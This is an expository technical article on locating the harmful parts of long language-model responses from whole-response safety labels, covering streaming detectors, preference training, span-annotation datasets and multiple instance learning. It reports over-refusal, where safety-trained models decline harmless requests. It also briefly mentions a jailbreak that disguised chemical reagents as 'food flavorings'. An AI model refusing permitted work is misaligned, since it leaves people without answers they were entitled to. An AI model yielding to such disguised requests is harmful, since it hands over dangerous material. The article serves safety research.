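# Locating the harmful parts of a long response from labels on whole responses

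## Why a long response usually carries a single safety label

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a single response can run to thousands of tokens. To make such a model safe, developers collect examples of good and bad responses. A paid rater, or increasingly another language model, reads each response and labels the whole of it harmful or harmless. But usually only parts of a harmful response are harmful. Localization means assigning harmfulness scores to those parts, whether they are tokens, spans of several tokens, sentences or reasoning steps. In the hard version of the task, the only information about harmfulness is the label on the whole response. The scores are useful to people who build detectors that block harmful text and people who train models to decline harmful requests.

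Take a response of six sentences. A user has asked about a hazardous substance, and the model replies with:

1. a greeting;
2. a line of background, of the sort any encyclopedia prints;
3. a warning that the substance can injure people;
4. an instruction that would let a reader do serious harm with it;
5. a general tip, to keep the room well aired;
6. a closing line that offers more help.

If only the fourth sentence of a six-sentence response is dangerous, a rater will still mark the whole response harmful, and rightly, since nobody should deliver it as it stands. The dataset then contains all six sentences but only one harmful-or-safe label, which doesn't identify the dangerous sentence.

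That bit is a response-level label. If the judgment also considers the user's prompt, as a good safety judgment often must, the label is called exchange-level. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looks innocent to anyone who has not read the request. Judging the prompt alone is not enough either. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models answer about 6,000 prompts. Labels on the prompts matched labels on the resulting exchanges only 50.46% of the time, mostly because the models gave safe answers to prompts marked as malicious. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

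### Why raters judge the whole response

Most public safety datasets label only whole responses, according to *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026). BeaverTails, which *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses as training data, labels each response safe or unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF adds 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), but these also apply to the whole response. Both datasets are still in use, and *GLiGuard* (2026) tests its safety classifier on them. The newer corpus from Mishra and colleagues also has one label per response. A language model labeled its 41,944 exchanges by judging whether each response complies with a malicious intent. Two people who checked 1,050 of the exchanges agreed with each other on 92.6%.

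The usual explanation for single labels is cost. Wei and colleagues call token-level annotation costly and hard to scale, and timing studies partly support them. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took 56 seconds on average to judge harmlessness and about five times as long to talk through their reasons. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians took 239 seconds to rate a whole medical answer and 460 seconds to rate up to six of its sentences one by one.

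But CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found that highlighting added little time. Their annotators took 455 seconds to highlight what they liked and disliked in two long responses and then pick the better one, compared with 419 seconds to pick alone. This is probably because anyone comparing two long responses closely already finds most of what is wrong with them. A quick harmlessness check doesn't require such close reading, so highlighting does add significant time to that kind of labeling.

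Disagreement between annotators is the better reason for using a single label. The annotators in the span study agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on exact spans. The low agreement on spans slightly overstates the problem, because the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault and might well have endorsed each other's highlights. Agreement also seems to be easier on shorter texts. Raters in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) agreed about as well on which words were toxic (0.55 on a comparable scale) as on whether the text was toxic (0.56).

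Judging sentence by sentence raised the physicians' agreement on medical correctness from 0.74 to 0.90 but lowered their agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32, presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on the sentences around it. Harm is sometimes clear from a single sentence and sometimes depends on context. Raters would have little trouble judging the dangerous instruction in the example, but two careful people could disagree about whether the tip about airing the room is ordinary good advice or a step in the recipe.

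Automatic labeling has not solved this problem, at least not at low cost. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tried two automatic ways of marking harmful words. They compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave to each word, and asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the response became harmless. They rejected both methods after checking the results by hand. GPT-4o-mini is weak by today's standards, so a stronger model might do better.

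### What one label teaches about a harmless sentence

Developers use response-level labels mainly to train harm classifiers and reward models, and to train the language model itself on preferences. The background in sentence two is a good test case because it is harmless but appears in a response labeled harmful.

A harm classifier takes in a response and outputs the probability that it is harmful. If it gives a single score after the last token, the training data constrain only that score. They don't indicate whether a sentence of background information contributes to the harm. If such sentences appear mostly in harmful responses, the classifier can lower its training error by treating them as a sign of harm.

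A streaming detector is harder to train because it scores the response while the model is still writing, so that it can cut the response off midway. This requires a score at every token, but the dataset labels only whole responses. The simplest remedy is broadcasting, which means copying the response's label onto every token and training as if each copy were correct. In the example, this gives five of the six sentences a false label. The error is large in real data too, since Li and colleagues marked only about a third of the words in harmful responses as harmful. A detector can instead score the parts and pool those scores into one, which is the idea behind multiple instance learning.

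Cunningham and colleagues work through the consequence of broadcasting. If two responses open with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to the dangerous instruction, broadcasting labels the shared opening 1 in one response and 0 in the other. For a predicted probability *q*, the standard training loss on the opening is then −log *q* − log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.5. The detector therefore learns to give a greeting and a line of background an even chance of being harmful. More generally, if a fraction *h* of the responses with this opening turn out harmful, the best score for the opening is *h*. This score is a sound forecast of how the response will end but a wrong judgment of the text so far, and a detector that acts on it will stop harmless text because of what often comes next.

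Wei and colleagues trained one streaming detector with broadcast labels throughout. For a second, they replaced the broadcast labels over five passes through the data with token-level targets built from the detector's own earlier scores. Judged at the final token, the two performed almost equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.7 and 93.7. Judged midstream, the detector with broadcast labels flagged 137 harmless responses, compared with 38 for the one with refined targets. The broadcast detector also missed fewer harmful responses, 10 compared with 31, so part of the difference is that it flags too readily, which a higher threshold might correct. Total errors more than halved with the refined targets. These results come from one benchmark, and Wei and colleagues designed the refinement they were testing.

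A reward model also gives a whole response one number, but it learns from comparisons. Raters choose between two responses to the same prompt. Training then minimizes −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where *r* is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For some safety datasets, raters choose twice, once for usefulness and once for safety, so that developers can train a separate cost model; *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one such dataset. Either way, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The background sentence could account for all of that difference or none of it, and the loss would be the same. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, the language model writes responses and training shifts it toward those that score well, using one number for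 all the tokens in each response.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train the language model on the pairs directly, by minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(\text{chosen}) - s(\text{rejected})\,]\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

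Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is either of the two responses. The score *s* replaces the reward model's *r* and measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. π<sub>θ</sub> gives the probabilities from the model being trained, and π<sub>ref</sub> gives those from a frozen reference model, normally the same model before this training began. The constant β controls how far the trained model can move from the reference. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

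The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Every token of the rejected response therefore has the same weight in the loss, and DPO pushes against the background sentence with the same coefficient as against the dangerous instruction. The effects can still differ, because the probability of a token that was already almost certain changes little. If the chosen response opened with the same greeting and background word for word, the terms for those sentences would cancel exactly. But safety pairs need not share an opening. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which the chosen response is a refusal that the model wrote on instruction, and a refusal contains no background sentence to cancel against.

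### Two ways to lose a harmless answer

This matters because the background sentence can also appear in harmless responses. For example, a chemistry student might ask for only that background. Collateral refusal occurs when a safety measure blocks a harmless request or answer, and this can happen to the student in two ways.

A false alarm occurs when a detector blocks harmless text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) study probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They trace false alarms to a handful of high-scoring tokens, since experts doing legitimate work use much the same vocabulary as people who want a weapon. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. On live traffic nobody knows for certain which cases are harmless, so developers tend to report the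 share of all queries blocked, which includes justified blocks. That share was 0.05% for the latest system from Cunningham and colleagues, down from 0.38% for an earlier one.

In the other form, over-refusal, the model itself declines a harmless request. *Blind Refusal* (2026) attributes this to safety training, which also makes models refuse harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The paper cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 leading models. Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that sound sensitive and counting the refusals. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark and 214 from another, XSTest, and counts both outright and indirect refusals.

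The two forms differ in how directly localization could help. A detector raises a false alarm over text that already exists, so scoring the parts of that text more accurately bears directly on the mistake. A model that over-refuses typically does so at the start of its answer, based on the prompt, before it has written any background sentences. Knowing which sentence of an earlier response was dangerous might help with over-refusal, but the connection is less direct and the benefit has to be demonstrated.

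The remaining questions are whether the response-level label alone is enough to find the dangerous fourth sentence, and whether finding it keeps the student's harmless request from being treated as harmful.

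## What can be meant by the harmful part of a response

To say whether a response-level label is enough to find the dangerous sentence, one first has to say what counts as finding it. The six-sentence example makes this look easy, because sentence four stands out on any reading. Many responses are messier, and people who talk about locating harm have at least four different targets in mind. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub> the sentences of the response, and *H* a careful rater's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The harmful part could be:

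- text that is harmful on its own, meaning any sentence *y*<sub>i</sub> with *H*(*y*<sub>i</sub>) = 1 when the rater sees nothing else;
- the onset, which is the smallest *t* for which *H*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>…*y*<sub>t</sub>) = 1, or in words the first point at which the text so far is harmful;
- the removable part, which is the smallest set of sentences whose deletion leaves a harmless response;
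- the earlier choice, which is the sentence that did most to make a harmful ending likely. If *V*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the finished response will be harmful, given the prompt and the first *t* sentences, this is the sentence with the largest rise *V*<sub>t</sub> − *V*<sub>t−1</sub>.

In the example, sentence four is harmful on its own and is the onset of the harm, and deleting it makes the rest safe. But suppose the greeting in sentence one is "Of course, I'd be glad to explain." A model usually complies after an opening like this and declines after an apology, so the choice that led to the harm may well have been made earlier, in the greeting.

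The earlier choice depends on the model as well as the text, since another model might open just as warmly and then change course. To estimate how likely a partial response is to end badly, developers sample rollouts, which are continuations of it, and count how many do. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming detector, made training labels this way. They sampled several rollouts from each partial response, took the share of unsafe ones as the risk, and had a language model check the result.

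### Four cases that pull the targets apart

| Case | Harmful on its own | Onset | Removable part | Earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences harmful only together | Neither | The later sentence | Either sentence | Possibly before both |
| A harmless word in a harmful plan | Not the word | Where the plan becomes usable | The word, only if the plan fails without it | Usually the decision to write the plan |
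| A warning followed by instructions | The instructions | The first instruction, or the line announcing it | The instructions | The turn away from the warning |
| Harm that depends on the prompt | Possibly nothing | The first sentence that serves the request | Often the whole answer | The first sign of compliance |

The harmful part is hardest to define when two sentences are harmful only together. Suppose a cleaning guide tells readers to pour one product into a bucket and, three sentences later, to add another that reacts with it to produce a poisonous gas. A rater who saw either sentence alone would judge it harmless. The onset is the later sentence, but swapping the two would move the onset to the sentence about the other product. Deleting either sentence makes the guide safe, so the removable part isn't unique.

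*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) studies a close parallel in models that read images. It uses 167 pairs of an image and a request that are harmless separately but harmful together. Replacing either half with a harmless substitute should turn a refusal into an answer. The paper's model has one term for the image alone, one for the request alone and one for their interaction, and in pairs like these the harm comes from the interaction.

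The same reasoning applies to sentences, which complicates any method that scores each sentence separately. If a sentence's score is the amount of harm that deleting it removes, both sentences in the cleaning guide score 1, although there is only one harm. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, would give each sentence a half, but both ways of scoring are conventions. Repetition causes the opposite problem. If a response gives the same dangerous instruction twice, deleting either copy alone leaves the harm in place, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time will find no harmful part.

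Harmless words in a harmful plan are mostly a problem when the labelled units are too small. The word "ladder" is harmless even in a burglary plan, but the phrase around it may not be. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) marked spans in 6,011 user prompts and required annotators to select a whole expression and judge it in context, so they marked "steal from a church" rather than "steal". They also marked "kill the lights" as explicitly harmless, to teach a detector that an alarming verb alone doesn't make a phrase harmful. Judging whole expressions in context would also apply to responses.

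When a response moves from a warning to instructions, nearly everyone would agree that the instructions are harmful, but people can disagree about where the harmful text begins. One example from Li and colleagues says that poaching is illegal, then says "However" and announces a step-by-step guide. The announcement has no usable content, so a strict rater would mark the harmful text as starting at the first step, while a cautious rater would start at the announcement. Such responses can confuse people even when they only have to judge the whole response. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that its two annotators sometimes disagreed when the model said it couldn't help and then gave other harmful content, though under 1% of responses were ambiguous.

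When harm depends on the prompt, as in the "food flavorings" attack, a response read without the prompt may contain no harmful part. Every target except harm on its own still makes sense in this case, as long as the rater sees the prompt.

### Which use needs which target

A streaming detector needs to find the onset, because stopping later lets the user read harmful text and stopping earlier cuts off text that is harmless so far. Some developers might prefer to stop at the earlier choice, before any harm appears, although this means acting on a forecast and has the same bad effect on harmless responses as broadcasting.

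For editing, the removable part is the right target. There may be several, but any of them will do. After the deletion, the editor has to judge the remaining text again. In the six-sentence example, deleting everything that sounds dangerous might remove the warning in sentence three and leave the reader worse off.

It is harder to decide which part training should target. If the aim is to stop a model using slurs, it makes sense to lower the probability of text that is harmful on its own. With dangerous instructions, the model has accepted the request well before sentence four, so it seems better to correct that earlier choice. But the chemistry student's harmless answer may begin with the same friendly greeting. Training can in principle treat the two greetings differently, since the model sees the prompt before it writes either one. If training fails to do this, the model will refuse the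 student too.

### Human highlights in short posts

The oldest of these datasets come from online comment moderation, where the purpose was to show human moderators which words to look at. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, describe a competition that used 10,629 comments earlier raters had found toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Crowdworkers highlighted the word sequences that made each comment toxic. If they thought the comment wasn't toxic, or that all of it should be highlighted, they ticked a box and highlighted nothing. A character counted as toxic if most of the crowdworkers who rated the comment had highlighted it.

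Agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.61 on a first set of 35 comments and above 0.55 on larger samples. But the task was fairly easy, because the comments averaged about 200 characters and most of the agreed spans in the training data were single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent. The winning system scored 70.83 on character-level F1. A list of words taken from the training spans scored 64.98, with higher precision than the winner. So a system could get most of the winning score by recognizing insults, which are harmful on their own.

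The method has little to offer when toxicity isn't in particular words. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, extended the data to about 11,000 toxic comments with three raters each, and about 5,000 of them had no agreed toxic span. One such comment, which complains about "all these Portlanders" moving to California and ruining the culture, has a hostile message but no hostile phrase. Raters also agreed more on where the toxicity was when they agreed that the comment was toxic. On a sample of 87 comments with five raters each, kappa was 0.65 where all five found the comment toxic, 0.55 where a majority did, and 0.48 overall.

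These empty cases also distort the scores. On a comment with no agreed span, a system gets full marks if it returns nothing and zero if it returns anything. A system that never highlighted a word would therefore score about 45 on the 2022 data, compared with 41.0 for a word list and 63.0 for the best system. The competition data had fewer such comments, 6.1% by the count in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), probably because of different rules for choosing comments and merging highlights. The competition data also contain no harmless comments, as the same paper points out, so a good score on them is no evidence that a system leaves harmless text alone.

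HateXplain (2021) covers posts from Twitter and Gab. It labels each post as hateful, offensive or normal and names the targeted group. Annotators also had to highlight the words that could justify their label. These words may differ slightly from the harmful part, since the name of the targeted group may help to justify a verdict of hate speech without being harmful. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* notes that no agreement figure exists for the highlights. Agreement on the label was 0.46 on a scale comparable to kappa, according to *Something Just Like TRuST*. The highlights also transfer badly to other data. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues turned them into a word list and tried it on their own 2022 data, it scored 10.6, compared with 7.3 for random guessing. They attribute the low score to hate speech being only one kind of toxicity.

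### FineHarm and its content words

Short comments are a poor guide to a language model's long responses, so Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label on every word. They first tried and rejected two automatic methods, each of which roughly corresponds to one of the four targets.

Large gaps between the safety-trained and uncensored models' probabilities (the threshold was 0.5) presumably appear where the safety-trained model would have stopped complying, so that method comes closer to locating the earlier choice than the harmful text. Having GPT-4o-mini delete text was a direct attempt to find the removable part, but its instructions can't have helped, because their worked example removes "request" from a polite refusal and "regardless of" from a sentence about treating everyone with respect.

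The procedure that Li and colleagues kept has three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers discard any response whose sentence labels contradict its overall label. A harmful response must contain at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response none.
3. In each harmful sentence, every content word (a noun, verb or adjective, for example) counts as harmful. Words such as "of" and "and" don't, and neither does anything in a harmless sentence.

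Under this rule, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words are harmful in harmful responses to harmful prompts. Those responses average 21 sentences, so about ten in each are labeled harmful, a much larger share than one dangerous sentence among six. Some of the gap must be real, because a response that sets out a crime step by step contains many harmful sentences. But some of it probably comes from the instructions to the labeling model, which was told to find sentences that were "harmful or sensitive". Encyclopedia background about a dangerous substance is sensitive but not harmful. The instructions also used a sentence that merely announces detailed steps for hurting a public figure as an example of a harmful one. Although the model was told to check the user's input, the template supplied only the response, so harm that depends on the prompt would have been hard to detect.

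For FineHarm, Li and colleagues started with 29,564 harmless responses and kept 16,245. The consistency check is the only filter they describe at this stage. If it removed all the missing responses, the labeling model found a harmful sentence in 45% of the responses that were harmless overall, while it contradicted the label on only 9% of the harmful ones. The missing responses are presumably harmless ones that touch on sensitive matters, which a detector is also most likely to block by mistake. FineHarm is therefore a weak test of whether better localization reduces false alarms.

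Besides checking the labels by hand, Li and colleagues compared the three methods by training a detector on each method's labels. The content-word rule gave the highest F1, 97.9, against 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for the probability gap. But these scores only measure whether the detector classified whole responses correctly, which it could do even if the wrong words were marked as harmful.

### Judging growing prefixes

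Ant Group inspected FineHarm by hand and found "substantial noise" in the word labels, though it gives no error rate. Its more fundamental objection is that harm often arises from a combination of words in context, so a single token has no stable label. It also found that unsafe responses in existing datasets mostly turn harmful near the start. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that harmful words are spread roughly evenly through FineHarm's responses. If ten harmful sentences fell at random among 21, the first would come, on average, at the second sentence. When harm starts this early, a detector could do well by reacting to the prompt or the opening words, without ever having to process a long harmless passage without flagging anything.

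Ant Group's alternative, SingStreamBench, labels the onset directly. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, judges the first sentence, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on until it judges a prefix unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added. For the cleaning guide, this method places the onset at the second product, while labeling sentences one at a time could not give a definite answer.

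To make the onset hard to guess, Ant Group also varied the surrounding text. In some samples, a model safely refuses a harmful request or continues a harmless opening harmlessly, and a detector should do nothing. Other samples put background or a disclaimer before the harmful text, add background to the prompt, or place one harmful question among harmless ones. The full set has 2,428 samples, and people have checked a core set of 210.

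The change in labels affects test results. Ant Group measured how often a harmful token scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine detector configurations scored between 0.946 and 0.957 on FineHarm, and between 0.868 and 0.960 on the core set of SingStreamBench. Ant Group built both SingStreamBench and the detector that scored highest, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the wider spread doesn't depend on which detector ranked first.

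Accuracy on whole responses appears to be a poor guide to accuracy about location, which bears on Li and colleagues' choice of labels. Kelp, an Alibaba method that Ant Group retrained for the comparison, was the best of the nine detectors at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, scoring 0.994. On individual tokens it scored 0.909, the lowest of the five detectors that use a model's internal activations.

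Onset labels don't identify which later sentences are harmful. In the six-sentence example, the tip about airing the room and the closing offer of help would both count as unsafe because they come after the onset. Using these labels also assumes that text stays harmful once it has become harmful. That is reasonable for dangerous instructions, which a reader can't unlearn, but less reasonable for a response that quotes propaganda and then rebuts it, where an early prefix might look unsafe although the whole response is fine.

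### Exactly one span per response

In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) change a model's behavior by turning individual neurons up or down. To choose the neurons, they need marked examples of words that the model should write less often. For toxicity, a classifier first labels each response. GPT-5.6-sol must then copy exactly one unbroken span from it word for word, and may not dispute the label. If it finds no toxic expression, it must pick a "contextual" fragment instead, with a note that the fragment isn't necessarily toxic by itself.

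This protocol always returns a span, even for responses like the complaint about Portlanders, where most people found nothing to highlight. In the cleaning guide, it would have to mark either one product or everything between the two. Wu and colleagues concede that a single span may not capture complex behavior.

Yet on one small model, Qwen3-4B, the method using these spans cut the share of prompts that drew toxic text from 19.17% to 1.00%, with no loss in average capability. The method probably works even when some spans are misplaced because it averages over 500 responses, so this result is weak evidence that any given span is in the right place.

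For safety, Wu and colleagues collected refusals, marked the first phrase that signals refusal, such as "not ethical", and made that phrase more likely. Marking where a response refuses is the counterpart of marking where it complies. Their method marks no harmful text, which supports the idea that training can work on the decision to comply without locating any harmful sentence.

### What a score against each dataset measures

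These datasets' rules give different labels for the six-sentence response, so a detector could match one dataset perfectly and still do badly on another. None of them labels the removable part, so a developer who wants to edit responses can't use any of them as a direct test.

| Dataset | What its rule would probably mark in the six sentences | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2021 Task 5 | Nothing, since there is no insult | The system finds words that most raters consider abusive, in comments already known to be toxic |
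| HateXplain | Nothing, since there is no hate speech | The system finds words that people give as reasons for a label |
| FineHarm | The content words of sentence four, and perhaps those of two and three | The system finds content words in sentences that a language model considered harmful or sensitive |
| SingStreamBench | Everything from sentence four to the end | The system stays quiet before the onset and reacts after it |
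| CANS (toxicity spans) | One phrase, probably from sentence four | The system agrees with one language model's choice of a single span |

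## Multiple instance learning: scoring parts from a label on the whole

For each of those datasets, a person or a language model had to mark the parts. Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains a scorer for the parts using only the labels on whole responses, so developers need marked parts only to test the scorer.

The method comes from drug discovery. A molecule can take many shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. Measuring the molecule's activity doesn't show which shape was responsible. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, looked for an upper and a lower limit on each shape measurement, which together define a box. Every active molecule should have at least one shape inside the box, and no inactive molecule should have any.

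The group that carries the label, here the molecule, is a bag. Its members, the shapes, are instances. For a language model, the response is the bag and its sentences or tokens are the instances. Let *y*<sub>i</sub> be the unknown label of part *i*, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let *Y* be the known label of the response. The standard assumption is

$$Y = \max_i \, y_i$$

or in words, a response is harmful exactly when at least one of its parts is.

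This makes harmless responses more informative than harmful ones. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) write that a bag is negative only if all the instances in it are negative. A harmless response of six sentences therefore supplies six correct sentence labels, while a harmful one shows only that at least one of its six sentences is harmful. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that swapping the two labels would therefore change the problem, which isn't true of ordinary classification. Broadcasting produces false labels only in harmful responses, and MIL replaces the labels there with the weaker requirement that at least one sentence be harmful.

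In the six-sentence example, the line of background also appears in the chemistry student's answer, which is labeled harmless, so that line can't be what made the first response harmful. If other harmless responses contain the greeting, the warning, the tip and the closing offer, only the dangerous instruction could have made the first response harmful.

### One training step

Training repeats four steps:

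1. A network gives each part *i* a score *p*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1.
2. A pooling rule combines these scores into one score *P* for the response.
3. The loss measures how far *P* is from the label. It is −log *P* for a harmful response and −log(1 − *P*) for a harmless one.
4. The network's parameters change in the direction that lowers the loss.

The fourth step works backwards through the pooling rule. By the chain rule,

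$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P} \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}$$

where *L* is the loss. The first factor is the same for every part, and its sign depends only on the response's label. The second factor depends on the pooling rule, and it determines which parts' scores change and by how much. After training, a developer who wants to locate harm can ignore *P* and read the part scores.

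This design scores the parts and then pools the scores. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, contrast it with a design that pools the network's internal representations of the parts and classifies the result once. Pooling representations tends to classify whole bags better, presumably because it doesn't reduce each part to a single number before the decision. But it gives no score for any part.

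### Pooling rules and the parts they train

Suppose the network gives the six sentences scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05. The dangerous instruction has the 0.90, and the tip about airing the room has the 0.30. The common pooling rules turn these scores into very different verdicts on the response:

| Pooling rule | Response score *P* | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The highest *p*<sub>i</sub> | 0.90 |
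| Mean | Σ*p*<sub>i</sub> / *n* | 0.27 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − ∏(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) | 0.95 |
| Top-K | The mean of the *K* highest *p*<sub>i</sub> | 0.60 with *K* = 2 |
| Exponential softmax | Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>e<sup>*p*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σe<sup>*p*<sub>i</sub></sup> | 0.37 |
| Linear softmax | Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>² / Σ*p*<sub>i</sub> | 0.60 |

Noisy-or treats the scores as independent chances of harm and computes the chance that at least one part is harmful. The two softmax rules are averages in which higher-scoring parts have more weight. (Cunningham and colleagues apply softmax weights to the loss at each token instead.)

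The rules also differ in which sentences they train. The next table gives ∂*P*/∂*p*<sub>i</sub>, the rate at which *P* rises with each sentence's score. If the response is harmful, training raises the scores of sentences with positive entries and lowers the scores of those with negative entries, with larger entries producing stronger effects. If the response is harmless, the directions reverse.

| Pooling rule | Greeting | Background | Warning | Instruction | Tip | Closing |
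|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Noisy-or | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top-K (*K* = 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential softmax | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Linear softmax | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.12 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Maximum pooling follows the standard assumption most closely, but it trains on only the highest-scoring sentence in each response. If the wrong sentence scores highest early on, training raises its score, which may not fall until training reaches a harmless response with a similar sentence. A second dangerous instruction in the same response gets no training as long as the first scores higher.

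Mean pooling has nearly the same fault as broadcasting. In a harmful response, training pushes up the greeting's score as strongly as the instruction's, and the loss reaches zero only when all six sentences score 1. Averaging also dilutes harm in long responses. If one sentence out of sixty scores 0.90 and the rest score 0.05, the mean is 0.06.

Noisy-or makes the opposite error. Sixty harmless sentences that each score 0.05 pool to 0.95, the same as the example with the dangerous instruction. On a harmless response, its loss is the sum of −log(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) over the parts, the same loss as broadcasting the harmless label to every part. This is correct under the standard assumption, so noisy-or's weakness is in harmful responses, where many small scores can combine to match the label even if no sentence stands out.

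### Pooling rules compared on sound recordings

The clearest comparisons of these rules come from audio, where researchers want to know when a sound occurs but have labels only for whole recordings. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained speech recognizers on lists of the phonemes (speech sounds) in each utterance, without their order or timing. The phoneme error rate was 40.7% with maximum pooling and 91.5% with noisy-or, compared with 14.9% for a system also trained on the order of the phonemes.

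The noisy-or system failed as the arithmetic predicts. It scored one phoneme at about 0.02 in each of an utterance's 130 time steps. These scores pooled to 0.93, so training put almost no pressure on the system to raise any of them. Neighboring time steps are also strongly correlated, so one mistaken peak lasting several steps counts as several independent mistakes, and the system learned to avoid peaks. The same could happen when scoring a response, because neighboring tokens are correlated too.

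In a second experiment, on traffic and warning sounds, the two rules were about equally good at naming the sounds in a recording (F1 of 50.1 for maximum pooling and 49.6 for noisy-or). When Wang and colleagues measured how well each rule located the sounds, after tuning both systems' thresholds on the test data, maximum pooling scored 45.8 and noisy-or 40.9. A developer who checked only the labels on whole recordings would have missed this difference in location accuracy.

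In a follow-up with five rules, Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, used about 50,000 ten-second recordings for training and 488 with marked times for testing. The results for location were:

| Pooling rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Mean | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Exponential softmax | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
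| Linear softmax | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Attention | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |

Maximum pooling missed most of the sounds, and mean pooling found more of them but also made many false detections. Linear softmax did best because of the negative entries in its row of the gradient table. When a recording contains the sound, training with linear softmax raises the scores above *P*/2 and lowers those below it, separating the two groups. The tip in the example has a score of 0.30 and *P*/2 is 0.298, so training would barely change the tip's score at first.

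With two million training recordings, mean pooling slightly overtook linear softmax in F1 (46.8 against 45.4), but it still made far more errors per true sound. In a harm detector, the extra errors would be false alarms on harmless sentences, so mean pooling is probably a poor choice however much data there is.

### Why an attention weight is not a harm score

Attention pooling learns how much each part should count. In the gated version from Ilse and colleagues, the network represents part *i* as a list of numbers *h*<sub>i</sub>, computes a weight *a*<sub>i</sub> from it and adds up the weighted representations:

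$$a_i = \frac{\exp\{w^\top(\tanh(V h_i) \odot \sigma(U h_i))\}}{\sum_j \exp\{w^\top(\tanh(V h_j) \odot \sigma(U h_j))\}}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

The model learns *w*, *V* and *U* during training. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists, so the σ term works as a gate that can shut off entries of the tanh term. A final classifier turns *z* into *P*. Every part receives gradient both directly, in proportion to its weight, and through the weight itself.

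The method classifies whole bags well. On 100 images of colon tissue, attention pooling classified whether an image contained a certain type of cell with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for maximum pooling of part scores. In one example, a heat map of the attention weights also largely matched the cells experts had marked. But Ilse and colleagues call attention only "a proxy" for instance scores, so a similar map of a response may not reliably show which parts are harmful.

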